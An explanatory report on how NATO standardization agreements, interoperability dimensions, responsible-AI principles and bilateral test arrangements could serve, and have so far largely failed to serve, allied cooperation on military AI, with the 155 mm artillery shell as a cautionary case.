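# NATO standardization agreements and interoperability as a model for allied military AI

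## NATO standardization and the 2021 proposal for military AI

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members keep their own armed forces and buy most of their own equipment, so much of their joint peacetime work is making sure those forces can fight together. A tanker aircraft from one country has to be able to refuel a fighter from another, and soldiers from different countries have to mean the same thing by the same word over the radio. The members do this work mainly through written standards. They recognized the need for common standards in 1950, a year after the alliance was founded, and set up a Military Standardization Agency in 1951. Since then they have concluded hundreds of standardization agreements, or STANAGs. NATO's *Standardization*, an overview page from October 2022, mentions standards for ammunition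 sizes, fuel connections at airfields and formats for sharing intelligence.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the old problem of interoperability again, this time in software. If an ally uses a program in a joint operation to identify vehicles in aerial images or recommend a course of action to a commander, the other allies need to know what data the program requires, how far they can rely on it and what their own rules allow them to do with its output. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), the defence analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman proposed that the United States and its allies address this through existing arrangements, including NATO standards, rather than wait for new treaties.

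### From requirement to review

In a STANAG, member nations agree to implement a standard, in whole or in part, with or without reservations, so that their forces can operate together. The STANAG itself is a cover document of a few pages. The standard is a separate document, which may be a NATO publication or a civilian document that NATO has adopted. NATO uses non-binding standardization recommendations for practices that are useful but do not affect interoperability.

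The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the rules for producing a STANAG, which have changed little in years. The current edition, Edition K, took effect on 1 July 2018 (Cristofari and Schmaglowski, *NATO Standardization Documents Development Process*, 2018), and the 2022 version kept the same process. The Estonian Defence Forces still cite Edition K as the basis for their own procedure (Kaitsevägi, *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes*, 2026). The process described below was therefore in force when Stanley-Lockman wrote.

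NATO's standardization process has seven phases and starts with a requirement. Sometimes senior leaders set the requirement, for instance when heads of government agree on a capability priority at a summit. In that case the allies have already endorsed it and cannot reject it. Otherwise, any interested party may submit a proposal that describes a deficiency, such as radio signals that proved incompatible during an exercise. The responsible NATO committee, called the tasking authority, asks the allies whether the need is real and whether they have the capacity to address it. If they do not confirm both, the proposal goes no further.

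If they do, the committee writes a standardization task that names a working group, a custodian for the draft, a deadline and the promulgation criteria, which are the conditions under which NATO will publish the finished STANAG. The committee sets these criteria separately for each STANAG and considers, among other things, which allies contribute most to the capability.

The working group drafts a new standard only as a last resort. It must first look for a suitable standard from outside NATO, and should generally prefer a civilian standard to a military one. If it finds none, it tries to modify an existing NATO standard, then looks for a civilian standards body that would write one jointly. The group also drafts the STANAG's implementation section, which lists specific actions for each nation. These may be changes to technical specifications and procurement programmes for equipment, or to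 manuals, training courses and exercises for doctrine.

The draft then goes to the allies for ratification. In NATO usage this is a government's formal response to a STANAG, and it need not involve a parliament. Each government works out what it would have to change at home, what that would cost and how long it would take. Myriounis (2018), in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, a Greek naval officer's briefing, laid out how Greece reaches its answer. Officials ask whether the country has a capability to which the standard applies, and if it has none, Greece does not participate. If it has one, they check the interoperability requirement, go through the effects on doctrine, training, budget and law, and forecast when implementation could happen. A government can give one of six responses:

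| Response | What the nation declares | Counts toward promulgation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Full agreement, with a timescale | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | General agreement, with a timescale, but concerns or obstacles in some areas | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Full agreement, no timescale yet | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | General agreement, no timescale yet, and concerns or obstacles in some areas | Yes |
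| Not ratifying | Disagreement, or inability to implement | No |
| Not participating | No involvement with the capability, no staff to assess the document, or no wish to take part | No |

A reservation is a formal statement of the part of a standard that a nation will not implement, or not in full. For example, a nation might accept a standard on exchanging imagery but enter a reservation against the section on a file type its systems cannot read. A nation can also attach a comment, but the comment may not limit what the nation has promised to do. Nations should revisit their reservations from time to time, and the working group has to consider them when it next reviews the standard.

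A response of "not ratifying" counts as an abstention unless the government also objects to promulgation. Any single ally can stop the process by objecting within the allotted time, which sends the documents back to the committee.

Four of the six responses count toward promulgation, but two of those four come without a date, and two allow for gaps that may differ between countries. A published STANAG is therefore good evidence that enough governments accepted a standard in principle, but much weaker evidence of what their forces can do.

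Once the responses meet the criteria and nobody has objected, the NATO office that administers standards asks the allies to approve promulgation under a silence procedure. If no ally objects within ten working days, the request passes and the office's director signs a letter that brings the STANAG into force. The committee can set a common effective date when everyone has to switch at the same time. An ally that missed the deadline must still respond, and any ally may change its response at any time.

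Implementation is then up to each nation, which puts the standard into its own equipment, doctrine, training or procurement and reports on progress through an electronic tool. The committees monitor these reports. Where a standard is critical to agreed defence priorities, they may encourage nations that are behind, but the directive gives the committees no stronger powers.

The working group reviews each standard at least every five years. The committee can approve a minor amendment alone, but a major revision produces a new edition that allies must ratify again. A fast track for urgent needs has shorter deadlines and a first review within two years, but committees may use it only exceptionally. This process is slow compared with software development, so a STANAG that fixed the properties of a particular AI model could be out of date before the last ally had responded. Requirements for how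 developers document their models might last for years.

### Three dimensions of interoperability

The purpose of NATO standardization is interoperability, the ability of different nations' forces to operate together. According to NATO's overview page *Interoperability* (April 2023), their equipment must be able to connect, communicate and exchange data and services, but it does not have to be the same. NATO divides interoperability into technical, procedural and human dimensions, and *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each.

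Technical interoperability concerns systems and equipment. If a Polish early-warning radar produces data that German missile defence systems cannot recognize, incoming missiles may get through. Procedural interoperability concerns doctrine, procedures and terminology. If two allies have different expectations about who can authorize a strike, they may block one that should go ahead or carry out one that nobody properly approved. Human interoperability concerns trust and mutual understanding, and requires at least a shared language. Troops who cannot convey critical information in English or French, NATO's official languages, cannot work in a common headquarters. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability Starts with People* (2026) also counts the ability to reach consensus among nations with different constraints as part of human interoperability.

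An operation usually needs technical, procedural and human interoperability at once. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability* (2025) gives the example of a Norwegian radar, a German air defence unit and a Dutch command post. A data link between them achieves little if their crews follow different procedures or have never trained together. For AI, the procedural dimension may be the most difficult, because software that recommends or takes action is built on someone's interpretation of what the rules allow. Stanley-Lockman warned in 2021 that allies who built AI decision aids on different doctrinal, legal and policy assumptions risked bringing systems to a coalition that their partners could not use.

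NATO grades interoperability from 0 to 3, and not every operation needs the highest level. At level 1, forces work in the same area toward the same goal but interact little; at level 2, they operate together through similar or complementary procedures; at level 3, they share networks, procedures and language. Deni and colleagues point out that level 1 may be enough for disaster relief in a low-threat environment. They also consider standards often necessary for interoperability but not always sufficient, which is why NATO supplements them with exercises, trials and training.

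### The toolbox report

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published Stanley-Lockman's report in August 2021. The report was written for the US Department of Defense and starts from competition with China and Russia. Stanley-Lockman argues that the United States has a network of allies that its rivals lack, and should use AI cooperation to preserve that advantage. The report therefore advises the US government on its own policy tools and is only partly a plan for NATO.

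Stanley-Lockman's central claim was that the Department could use its dozens of existing working arrangements with friendly militaries for AI cooperation in the near term. New agreements take long negotiations, and joint facilities require countries to pool money. She argued that early successes would build the trust needed for harder projects. She sorted the existing arrangements into three groups.

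The first is science and technology agreements, which include the procurement memoranda described below, agreements to share test facilities, and smaller bilateral projects. In June 2019, for example, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center agreed to work with Singapore's defence technology agency on AI for humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, a fairly uncontroversial subject.

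Another group is the US military's own research network abroad. The Army, Navy and Air Force run overseas offices that give grants to foreign scientists and watch for new technology, and they exchange engineers and officers with friendly forces. Stanley-Lockman found this network badly underused. It had no common database or directory of its activities, so researchers in one service might not know whom to tell in another, and little of what they learned reached the people who set strategy.

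The remaining group is multilateral bodies: NATO, the Five Eyes and the AI Partnership for Defense. The Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence closely and by 2021 had shared data for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center set up the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 as a forum without a formally negotiated agreement, which made it easier to include countries outside NATO. Seven of its sixteen members were then outside the alliance: Australia, Finland, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. Its first two meetings dealt with responsible AI, and the third added workforce issues. The members had talked more about policy than about exchanging data or technology, and she judged it too early to assess what the forum could do for research or testing.

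The report has four key findings:

- Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the work of checking that a system does what it should, is an important but under-represented part of military AI cooperation. Joint tests, trials, experiments, training, exercises and simulations could all contribute to it.
- Research on shared priorities under existing agreements can build good will for other kinds of AI cooperation, including alignment with democratic values.
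- Military AI cooperation is not purely technical. Contacts between policymakers and between personnel matter as much as technical measures.
- Allies and partners in the Indo-Pacific are under-represented in the main agreements and institutions.

None of the four mentions STANAGs. The report's first finding is about testing, and the passage on NATO standards takes up less than two of its 43 pages of text. The report makes an argument about what STANAGs could contribute, but it does not propose governing military AI by STANAG.

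### What NATO standards could add

That argument begins with NATO's standardization office, which in 2021 was still the largest military standards body despite funding cuts. This made it a natural place for allies to work out which civilian AI standards would suit military use and where armed forces needed their own. Existing STANAGs covered some of what AI depends on, including imagery formats, data storage interfaces and data links. In 2017 and 2018 NATO had also improved the data security provisions in its STANAGs, so that data labels covered integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

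Stanley-Lockman argued that NATO should avoid duplicating civilian work on AI standards and focus on linking technical requirements to military operations, which civilian bodies do not do. AI is a general-purpose technology, and those bodies were already moving toward standards for data protocols and model documentation. NATO could specify how robust a system has to be for a given mission, a question with no civilian equivalent. It could require developers to document the lighting conditions in their training data, since a system trained on daylight images may perform differently at dusk. It could also make the use of a decision aid depend on the setting, such as city or countryside, desert or mountains, open water or a coast with breaking waves, or whether there are people within a certain radius. The Royal Australian Air Force, for example, tested whether a search-and-rescue system could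 identify an orange life raft both on a river and on a sea with whitecaps. With such rules, an ally would know when it could transfer another country's system to its own surroundings and when it should not.

The advice against duplication was not new, since NATO's directive already required working groups to adopt suitable outside standards. The proposal to tie technical requirements to operations goes further. NATO treats equipment standards and operational standards as separate fields, and a rule about lighting conditions would have to cover both. In 2018, Myriounis had already listed assessing how the two kinds of standards affect each other among good practices. But the 2021 report gives no figures for robustness and no method for measuring it, so a working group would have little to propose to 30 governments. The documentation requirements look more practical, because a developer can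 record the lighting in a set of images before anyone has agreed how well the resulting system must perform.

Neither kind of standard was imminent in 2021. Stanley-Lockman suggested that allies could meanwhile agree on less formal quality controls, such as benchmarks, audit trails and reporting requirements, some of which might later become standards.

### Procurement memoranda and data annexes

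She proposed doing this interim work through reciprocal defense procurement memoranda. These are bilateral agreements in which the United States and another country lower barriers to each other's defense suppliers and provide for joint research, production and logistics. In 2021 the United States had such memoranda with more than two dozen countries, many of them NATO members. She suggested that the two governments could also use a memorandum to help each other carry out NATO standards.

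The parties to most of these memoranda can add a data exchange annex, which specifies the technical information they may exchange, often by weapon system and subsystem. Annexes are attractive for AI because governments can adjust the list to the sensitivity of the data. An annex between the United States and Israel covers methods of software development, and Stanley-Lockman took this as a model for allies, who could begin with how they build and manage software and leave sensor data for later. The memoranda could also support joint research on ways to avoid sharing raw data, such as federated learning, in which each party trains a model on its own data and shares only the results of the training, and synthetic data, which imitates the structure of real data without revealing it.

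She acknowledged that the option to write an annex does not mean anyone will use it. She also noted that contractors often own the rights to military data, so two governments may agree to an exchange and still need a company's consent. She described federated learning as immature and expensive, citing one estimate that its computing costs were ten times those of training on centralized data.

### The limits it concedes

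Stanley-Lockman acknowledged that consensus among all 30 countries then in NATO would be hard to reach, and that smaller groups of allies often cooperate outside the alliance's framework. Her companion brief, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), indicates how far apart allies were. The United States was then the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. France and Australia had articulated views, those of the United Kingdom and Canada were emerging, and those of Germany and the Netherlands were nascent. She based these categories on what governments had published, so a country that had published little may have had more developed views in private. All of these countries accepted that existing law applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions. They differed mainly in how they applied civilian ideas of accountability and trust to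 defence. NATO adopted its own Principles of Responsible Use later the same year.

In the toolbox report, Stanley-Lockman observed that nations find it harder to implement a STANAG than to agree on one, as one would expect from the rules on ratification. She thought the sensitivity of data would probably remain a core obstacle to the most advanced forms of AI cooperation. Even test results can be sensitive, because an ally can see from them where a system is vulnerable.

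The agreements on shared testing were also limited geographically. In 2021 they covered only two countries in the Indo-Pacific, Australia and New Zealand. Japan had a procurement memorandum and South Korea had a narrower one on quality assurance, but the United States would have had to negotiate new agreements for much else. This is a serious gap for a strategy directed largely at China, and NATO standards do little to fill it because partner nations may adopt them but do not ratify them.

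She argued only that governments had left the existing tools largely unused, not that these tools were the best or only ones. The report supports this modest claim well, repeatedly showing that a legal route exists for some kind of cooperation. It offers much less evidence on whether AI projects would succeed by that route, since most of its precedents involve older kinds of equipment and research.

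## What allies agree on paper and what they implement

Many governments do not file the reports that NATO expects on how they have implemented its standardization agreements (STANAGs). In Trabucchi's *Reviving Interoperability* (2020), a NATO briefing that the US Defense Standardization Program put online, one slide lists eleven joint doctrine publications and how many of NATO's then 29 members had filed an implementation report on each. The average was between nine and ten, about a third of the membership. The publication on deploying and redeploying forces had the most reports, 14, but it dated from 2008. Oceanographic support had the fewest, with 5. Reporting was no better overall on the subjects closest to current military uses of AI. Twelve allies had reported on joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, 9 on geospatial support and 7 on imagery intelligence, though that last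 publication was new in 2018.

Attendance at standardization meetings was also patchy. NATO's Military Committee has standardization boards for air, land, maritime, joint, logistic and medical matters. In 2018, between 4 and 11 allies missed more than half of the meetings, depending on the board.

The reporting figures are not a reliable count of which allies follow the standards. Trabucchi's charts separate "ratifying and implementing" from "implementation report", so a government can tell NATO that it is implementing a standard and never file the report. Some allies also had little to report. Landlocked Hungary, for example, has little need for naval oceanography standards. The figures show that NATO headquarters lacked a reliable picture of what its members' forces were doing. Some governments may have lacked one too, since Trabucchi recommended that each nation order a review of its own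 forces' use of NATO standards.

These figures are also old. Three countries have joined NATO since, and the war in Ukraine has given every ally a reason to take standards more seriously. But NATO still depends on governments to report on themselves. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) list this among the obstacles to NATO's work on new technology, noting that national authorities monitor certifications and codes of conduct.

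### What reservations cost: the 155 mm shell

NATO has a standard for 155 mm ammunition, which much of the allies' heavy artillery uses, but many allies have reserved the right to deviate from it. The consequences became obvious after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when allies sent Ukraine guns and shells from many countries. Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's Military Committee, told Reuters in 2023 that 14 nations had reserved this right, resulting in 14 different types of 155 mm ammunition.

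Bauer blamed the protection of national manufacturers. When defence budgets fell after the Cold War, governments steered the remaining orders to their own firms. He compared these firms to printer makers, who earn their money on ink, because a buyer whose gun takes only its maker's shells has to keep buying from that maker. The price of a shell had risen from 2,000 to 8,000 euros. Some of that rise would have happened even with a perfect standard, because Ukraine was firing thousands of rounds a day and the allies were all restocking at the same time.

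Protectionism explains only part of this. Osman Tasman gives a more technical explanation in *European Security & Defence*. A 155 mm round consists of a projectile, a fuze, a propellant charge and a primer, and each country tests only the combinations of parts and guns that it buys. NATO staff counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations across just five of the main producing countries. Ukrainian gunners sent photographs of the parts they had and asked whether they could fire a particular projectile with a particular charge from a particular gun. Experts could answer only if some country had tested the combination and reported it, or if they could make a reasonable estimate. NATO's compilation of national test results included no systems fielded after the mid-1990s.

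Even a favourable result in that compilation often does not help, because many countries don't recognize each other's tests and so repeat them. Maintenance contracts may also tie a gun to particular brands of ammunition. Withdrawing all 14 reservations would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved. Tasman might be inclined to look for causes outside NATO's committees, since he is a former secretary of NATO's Army Armaments Group and wrote with contributions from its experts, but he also lists the committees' possible inefficiency.

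Allies have done better with rifle ammunition than with artillery ammunition. NATO has two regional centres that test small-calibre designs by a common procedure. A design that passes gets a NATO number and an interchangeability mark, and the manufacturer later submits production samples to show that the product has not changed. Nobody has managed this for artillery, mainly because the tests cost far more and it is hard to pick a reference gun.

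In July 2026, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Türkiye agreed to develop a prototype for a generic 155 mm round. NATO (2026) expects the project to set the parameters for a fully interchangeable munition. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy are not among the nine. They may join later, but without the largest allies, a common round would just add another type of shell to those already in use.

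### Principles of Responsible Use

For AI, the allies have mostly agreed on principles. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, they commit to ensuring that the applications they develop or consider for deployment follow six of them:

- **Lawfulness:** Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People apply appropriate judgment and care, and there is clear human responsibility.
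- **Explainability and traceability:** Applications are appropriately understandable, and NATO or national bodies have ways to verify them.
- **Reliability:** Each application has explicit, well-defined use cases and undergoes testing for safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life.
- **Governability:** Operators can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
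- **Bias mitigation:** Developers take active steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and data sets.

Reliability and governability are the most concrete of the principles, because an inspector could ask for the list of use cases, the test results and a demonstration of the off switch. Much of the rest depends on the word "appropriate", which each ally interprets for itself. The principles leave existing obligations unchanged, and each ally can verify its own compliance without outside review.

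Defence ministers endorsed the principles as part of a strategy, so governments did not have to send in ratification responses, dates or reservations. This made agreement easier, but it also means allies learn less about one another from the principles than they would from a STANAG, where reservations at least put differences on record. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the NATO official David van Weel on this weakness: "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well."

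### The certification standard

In October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), which was to handle verification. Its first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. According to NATO's summary of the board's mandate, this would be a process standard, which would cover how people develop and review a system rather than set a score the system must reach. Once the board issued the standard, NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it, while allies could choose whether to adopt it.

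The board began work on the standard in February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that it would finish by the end of that year. There is no public sign that it has. Herzog and Kunertova, whose account runs to April 2024, describe a board set up to begin working on the standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), an overview page updated on 30 November 2026, has a timeline that lists the start of the work but not its completion.

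NATO may have something similar in internal use. In autumn 2024, Matthew Johnson, who directed responsible AI at the Pentagon, announced that his team had worked with NATO on a version of the team's Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who manage AI projects. The team had matched it to NATO's principles, but it was not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. Johnson hoped that aligned procedures would eventually let one country accept another's certification of a model without repeating the work. Artillery shows how valuable that would be and how rarely countries do it. NATO also wanted the DARB standard to give industry something to build to, which a private checklist cannot do.

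Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024 that takes account of generative AI and, for the first time, identifies AI-enabled disinformation as a concern (NATO, 2024). The outcomes in NATO's summary include a growing range of standards and assessment templates, growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, and the main elements of an alliance-wide TEVV system, which would use testing centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. The summary sets no dates or quantities for any of these. Its firmest commitment may be to "measurable steps" for bringing AI into allied forces through NATO's defence planning process, which sets capability targets for individual members. Those targets give NATO more leverage than a STANAG does, but an ally could meet a target for adopting AI with a system that no other ally can use.

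### No public STANAG for AI

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that NATO has promulgated a STANAG or a standardization recommendation specific to AI. On related subjects, Herzog and Kunertova mention new STANAGs for aerial and ground robotics, and in August 2025 NATO approved the public version of a Data Quality Framework, which it classes as strategic guidance (NATO 2025). A restricted AI standard could exist. The absence of one from NATO's timeline proves little, because the timeline covers strategies and programmes rather than individual standards.

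In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, called for agreed standards on how countries train and document models and how they attribute AI-enabled products, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). An official in his position would be unlikely to ask for these standards if NATO already had them.

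Lynch gave the example of two allies that each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labelling conventions and priorities. Each sends a NATO commander an intelligence report, but the reports contradict each other and the commander has no agreed basis for choosing between them. The kind of documentation Stanley-Lockman proposed in 2021 would help, for instance if it showed that one model had not been trained on images of snow-covered terrain. It would not always settle the matter, since two well-documented models can still produce conflicting reports. Lynch thought the next three years would determine whether NATO applied the rigour of its older standards to AI before the technology advanced beyond them. The record so far is not promising, since the certification standard alone is almost three years past its deadline.

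### Whose rules apply to a shared weapon

A commander who knows which model to trust also needs to know what the allies' rules permit. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardized machines but not authority thresholds, the conditions under which a nation's rules allow a system to use force, such as human approval of each strike.

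In the central case, several allies jointly operate a chain of sensors and weapons that works faster than a person can review each step. One ally requires a human to authorize every engagement. Another lets the system attack on its own inside a preapproved area. A third treats the same action as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorization. The allies have not agreed whose rule governs when a target appears. If the system fires under the loosest rule, the most cautious ally may find out afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade. It is also unsettled whether responsibility would lie with the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

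Oktenli argues that a coalition's commander may not be able to decide such things in time, because NATO's targeting doctrine assumes a deliberate process with decision points for the commander, and machine-speed systems are meant to act faster than that process.

I would not accept the whole of this argument at face value.

Oktenli's view that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied equipment work together is hard to reconcile with the artillery record. His evidence that allies' rules differ is also weaker than the three-ally case suggests. He cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, and a US directive that permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German government behind that agreement left office in 2025, and a weapon under close human supervision could satisfy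 both texts. The texts are more likely to conflict over a weapon that picks its own targets inside a pre-approved area, where the dispute would be whether approving the area counts as human control.

The allies also disagree on the vocabulary for that dispute. Oktenli notes that NATO expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. NATO's Science and Technology Organization nevertheless released a report on the concept in January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

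### Less time to agree

Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains why AI might make it harder for allies to decide together. Alliances decide by bargaining between governments with different interests, which takes time. Suppose an AI system detects that a rival is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. The allies may disagree about how to respond, and the launchers may be gone before the discussion ends.

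Lin-Greenberg also expected differences in trust to matter. In a 2018 survey, 21 percent of respondents in Canada trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. One government might act on a system's warning while another waited for confirmation. The survey covered the general public, however, and officers who have trained with a system may see it differently. Adversaries could make matters worse by faking recordings of allied leaders or corrupting shared data through whichever ally protected it least.

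Lin-Greenberg describes governments that have too little time to agree. In the case Oktenli describes, they have no time at all, and the outcome depends on how someone configured the software. Both arguments favour settling disagreements in advance. Lin-Greenberg thought this should be easier for formal alliances than for improvised coalitions, because alliances have institutions for it. NATO has those institutions, but six years later Oktenli could still find no common answer among its members on thresholds.

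### Would declared thresholds work?

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared autonomous system. The system would default to the most restrictive declared threshold and log which one it applied. Allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises.

The declarations have some precedent, since governments already enter reservations to STANAGs and tell NATO commanders about some limits on the use of their troops. But those limits are written in prose, which leaves room for interpretation, and software needs a definite value. Oktenli acknowledges that official US guidance describes the American standard as deliberately flexible. The United States would have to give up some of that flexibility to declare a threshold. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an enemy who learned when a network does not fire could plan around it.

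States have been reluctant to sign much weaker commitments. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed a list of recommendations at an international conference on military AI in Spain in 2026. This is weak evidence about NATO, since the conference was much wider than the alliance and endorsing public recommendations differs from making a confidential declaration to allies. Governments seem most likely to make declarations about narrow defensive tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles, where they have less to hide and fewer legal doubts.

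The default creates a problem because national rules cannot all be ranked by strictness. One ally might forbid autonomous attacks in cities, while another might forbid them against crewed vehicles. Neither rule is stricter, so the system would have to obey both. It could take only the actions that every ally permits. Adding an ally can therefore shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it.

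How much a delay for human approval matters depends on the task. Suppose the strictest ally requires a person to approve each interception, which takes 20 seconds. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in that time. If ten missiles arrive together and one officer reviews them in turn, the last approval comes after 200 seconds, when the last missile has flown 50 kilometres. The same 20 seconds would hardly matter for a planned strike on a bridge. A single threshold for every task would therefore cause needless delay, and allies would do better to declare separate thresholds for missile defence and for attacks on people or buildings.

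It would save time to let the system act while a person watches and can intervene, but this would not satisfy an ally that requires human approval beforehand. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that such supervision becomes a formality when the machine finishes before the person can react. Allies with permissive rules might instead keep a cautious ally's sensors and weapons off their fastest networks. Every government could then follow its own rules, but the forces would no longer be fully interoperable.

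## Joint exercises and shared testing

An ally that doubts another country's AI system can ask for evidence that it works, or run its own tests. The United States has bilateral agreements with many of its closest allies to use each other's test ranges, run tests together and exchange the results. Stanley-Lockman thought these agreements could get allies testing AI together sooner than building joint facilities would.

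### How the test agreements work

To share testing, two governments first sign a general memorandum, then agree a project arrangement for each piece of work that sets the site and dates. Under the most common type of arrangement, a country pays for each use of the other's range, so neither has to fund a shared facility. According to Stanley-Lockman, no other international agreement offers this pay-per-use option. An arrangement can cover multiple test periods over several years, which would suit AI because developers keep updating their models. The governments can also lend each other test equipment, post staff to each other's facilities and set up working groups that exchange data and test methods.

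The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, runs the American side. Its overview of fiscal year 2024, *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*, gives examples of how countries use the agreements. Germany arranged to test a new assault rifle at American ranges in desert, cold and tropical conditions. The US military tests oceanographic sensors from a Norwegian vessel in Norwegian waters. In both cases a country gets access to an environment it lacks at home.

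In 2021, Stanley-Lockman counted eleven countries with bilateral agreements: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A multilateral agreement also linked the Five Eyes countries. She described a second multilateral agreement, with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, as still under negotiation, but DOT&E says it was signed in January 2021, seven months before her report came out.

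The network has grown slowly since then. DOT&E counted twelve bilateral agreements in fiscal year 2023. In March 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Japan (DOT&E, 2024), which filled one of the gaps in the Indo-Pacific that Stanley-Lockman had pointed out.

There is little sign that allies use the agreements for AI. None of the descriptions of the 33 arrangements in effect in fiscal year 2024 mentions artificial intelligence. The three closest to AI concern the testing of autonomous robotic vehicles. The US Army agreed to transfer instruments and software to Germany for these tests, and working groups with Germany and Italy exchange data on how to conduct them. Some of the other projects, such as the tests of F-35 fighters, may involve AI that the overview doesn't mention. Still, the shortage of joint AI testing that Stanley-Lockman found in 2021 seems to have persisted in these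 agreements three years later.

New arrangements are also slow to set up. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the American armed services concluded or amended 73 acquisition-related arrangements in fiscal year 2022 but only 58 in fiscal year 2025. Officials partly blamed staff shortages and slow approvals. Review at the top level of the Pentagon typically takes 3 to 15 months, depending on the type of arrangement. The totals combine test-facility agreements with much larger development projects, so testing itself may not have declined. But a developer might replace a model more than once in 15 months, so allies would do better to add AI tests to an existing arrangement.

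### Why governments withhold test data

The agreements allow governments to exchange test data but do not oblige them to reveal everything. Stanley-Lockman expected some governments to hold back results that expose weaknesses. If a test report shows that a detector misses trucks under white netting, anyone who obtains the report can learn how to hide trucks from that detector. Sharing the report with more governments makes a leak more likely.

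AI makes sharing test results riskier. Attackers can alter an image in ways that people do not notice but that cause a model to misclassify it, sometimes with more confidence than it had about the original. Detailed records of a model's errors could help them find such alterations. If several allies build models from the same data or software libraries, one country's report may also describe weaknesses in the others' models.

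That last point is also the best reason to share, because an ally that never sees the report cannot fix the flaw in its own system. Stanley-Lockman suggested that allies pool structured test data to work out which attacks and failures are most likely, and that each country decide beforehand which parts of its testing it is most willing to exchange data on. The second suggestion is realistic, but governments will be most reluctant to share the results their allies most need.

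### Why a test result transfers poorly

Even with complete test data from one country, another country may learn little about how a model will perform in its own conditions. Developers build a learned model by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match labelled examples, rather than by writing rules, and they usually cannot list the features it relies on. A vehicle detector trained on desert images, for example, may rely on hard shadows on pale ground. As Stanley-Lockman noted, current methods validate such systems only for the specific context of the test.

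The numbers in this example are invented. Ally A has a model that finds military vehicles in drone images, and requires it to find at least 90 percent of them. Ally A tests the model on 1,000 images taken in desert daylight, each containing one vehicle. Ally B then tries the same model on 100 images from its own snow-covered training area.

| Test images (invented numbers) | Vehicles | Found | Share found | Meets the 90% requirement |
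|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A: desert, daylight | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | Yes |
| Ally B: snow | 100 | 62 | 62% | No |
| Both together | 1,100 | 1,012 | 92% | Yes |

The model passes on the desert images and fails badly on the snow images. It also passes on the combined set, because desert images outnumber snow images ten to one. If Ally A had included a few snow images in its own test and published only the total score, Ally B would have had no warning that the model fails in snow.

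Before accepting A's test, then, B would need separate results for each type of terrain, season, lighting condition, drone height and type of vehicle. It would also need the number of false alarms, because a model can find every vehicle by flagging every object in the image, and confirmation that none of the test images had been used in training. Finally, B would need to know the model's intended use, because 90 percent might be good enough for a tool that suggests images to an analyst but far too low for one that selects targets.

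If A has no results for snow, B has to produce them. A hundred images are enough to reject the model if it finds only 62 of 100 vehicles, because chance would not plausibly explain so low a result. They are not quite enough to accept a model that finds 95, because its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent and might still fall short of the requirement. With 380 out of 400, the range narrows to about 92 to 97 percent. These ranges assume that the images are independent, which 400 frames of the same parked truck would not be.

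The existing agreements could accommodate this test. Ally A could bring the model to Ally B's range as sealed software, pay to use the range and keep its training data to itself. Ally B would see how the model performs in B's snowy conditions. The two would still have to agree on who may keep the list of misses.

Suppose Ally A then retrains the model on B's images and raises its score in snow to 93 percent. The retraining also changes the internal numbers the model uses for desert images, so its desert score might drop from 95 to 88 percent. Ally A would have to repeat the test that the earlier version passed. Test results therefore need to identify the exact version of the model, and an ally that receives an update needs either new results or a good argument that the old ones still apply. Stanley-Lockman warned that when systems keep learning while in use, an existing certification may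 not cover the behaviour they pick up later.

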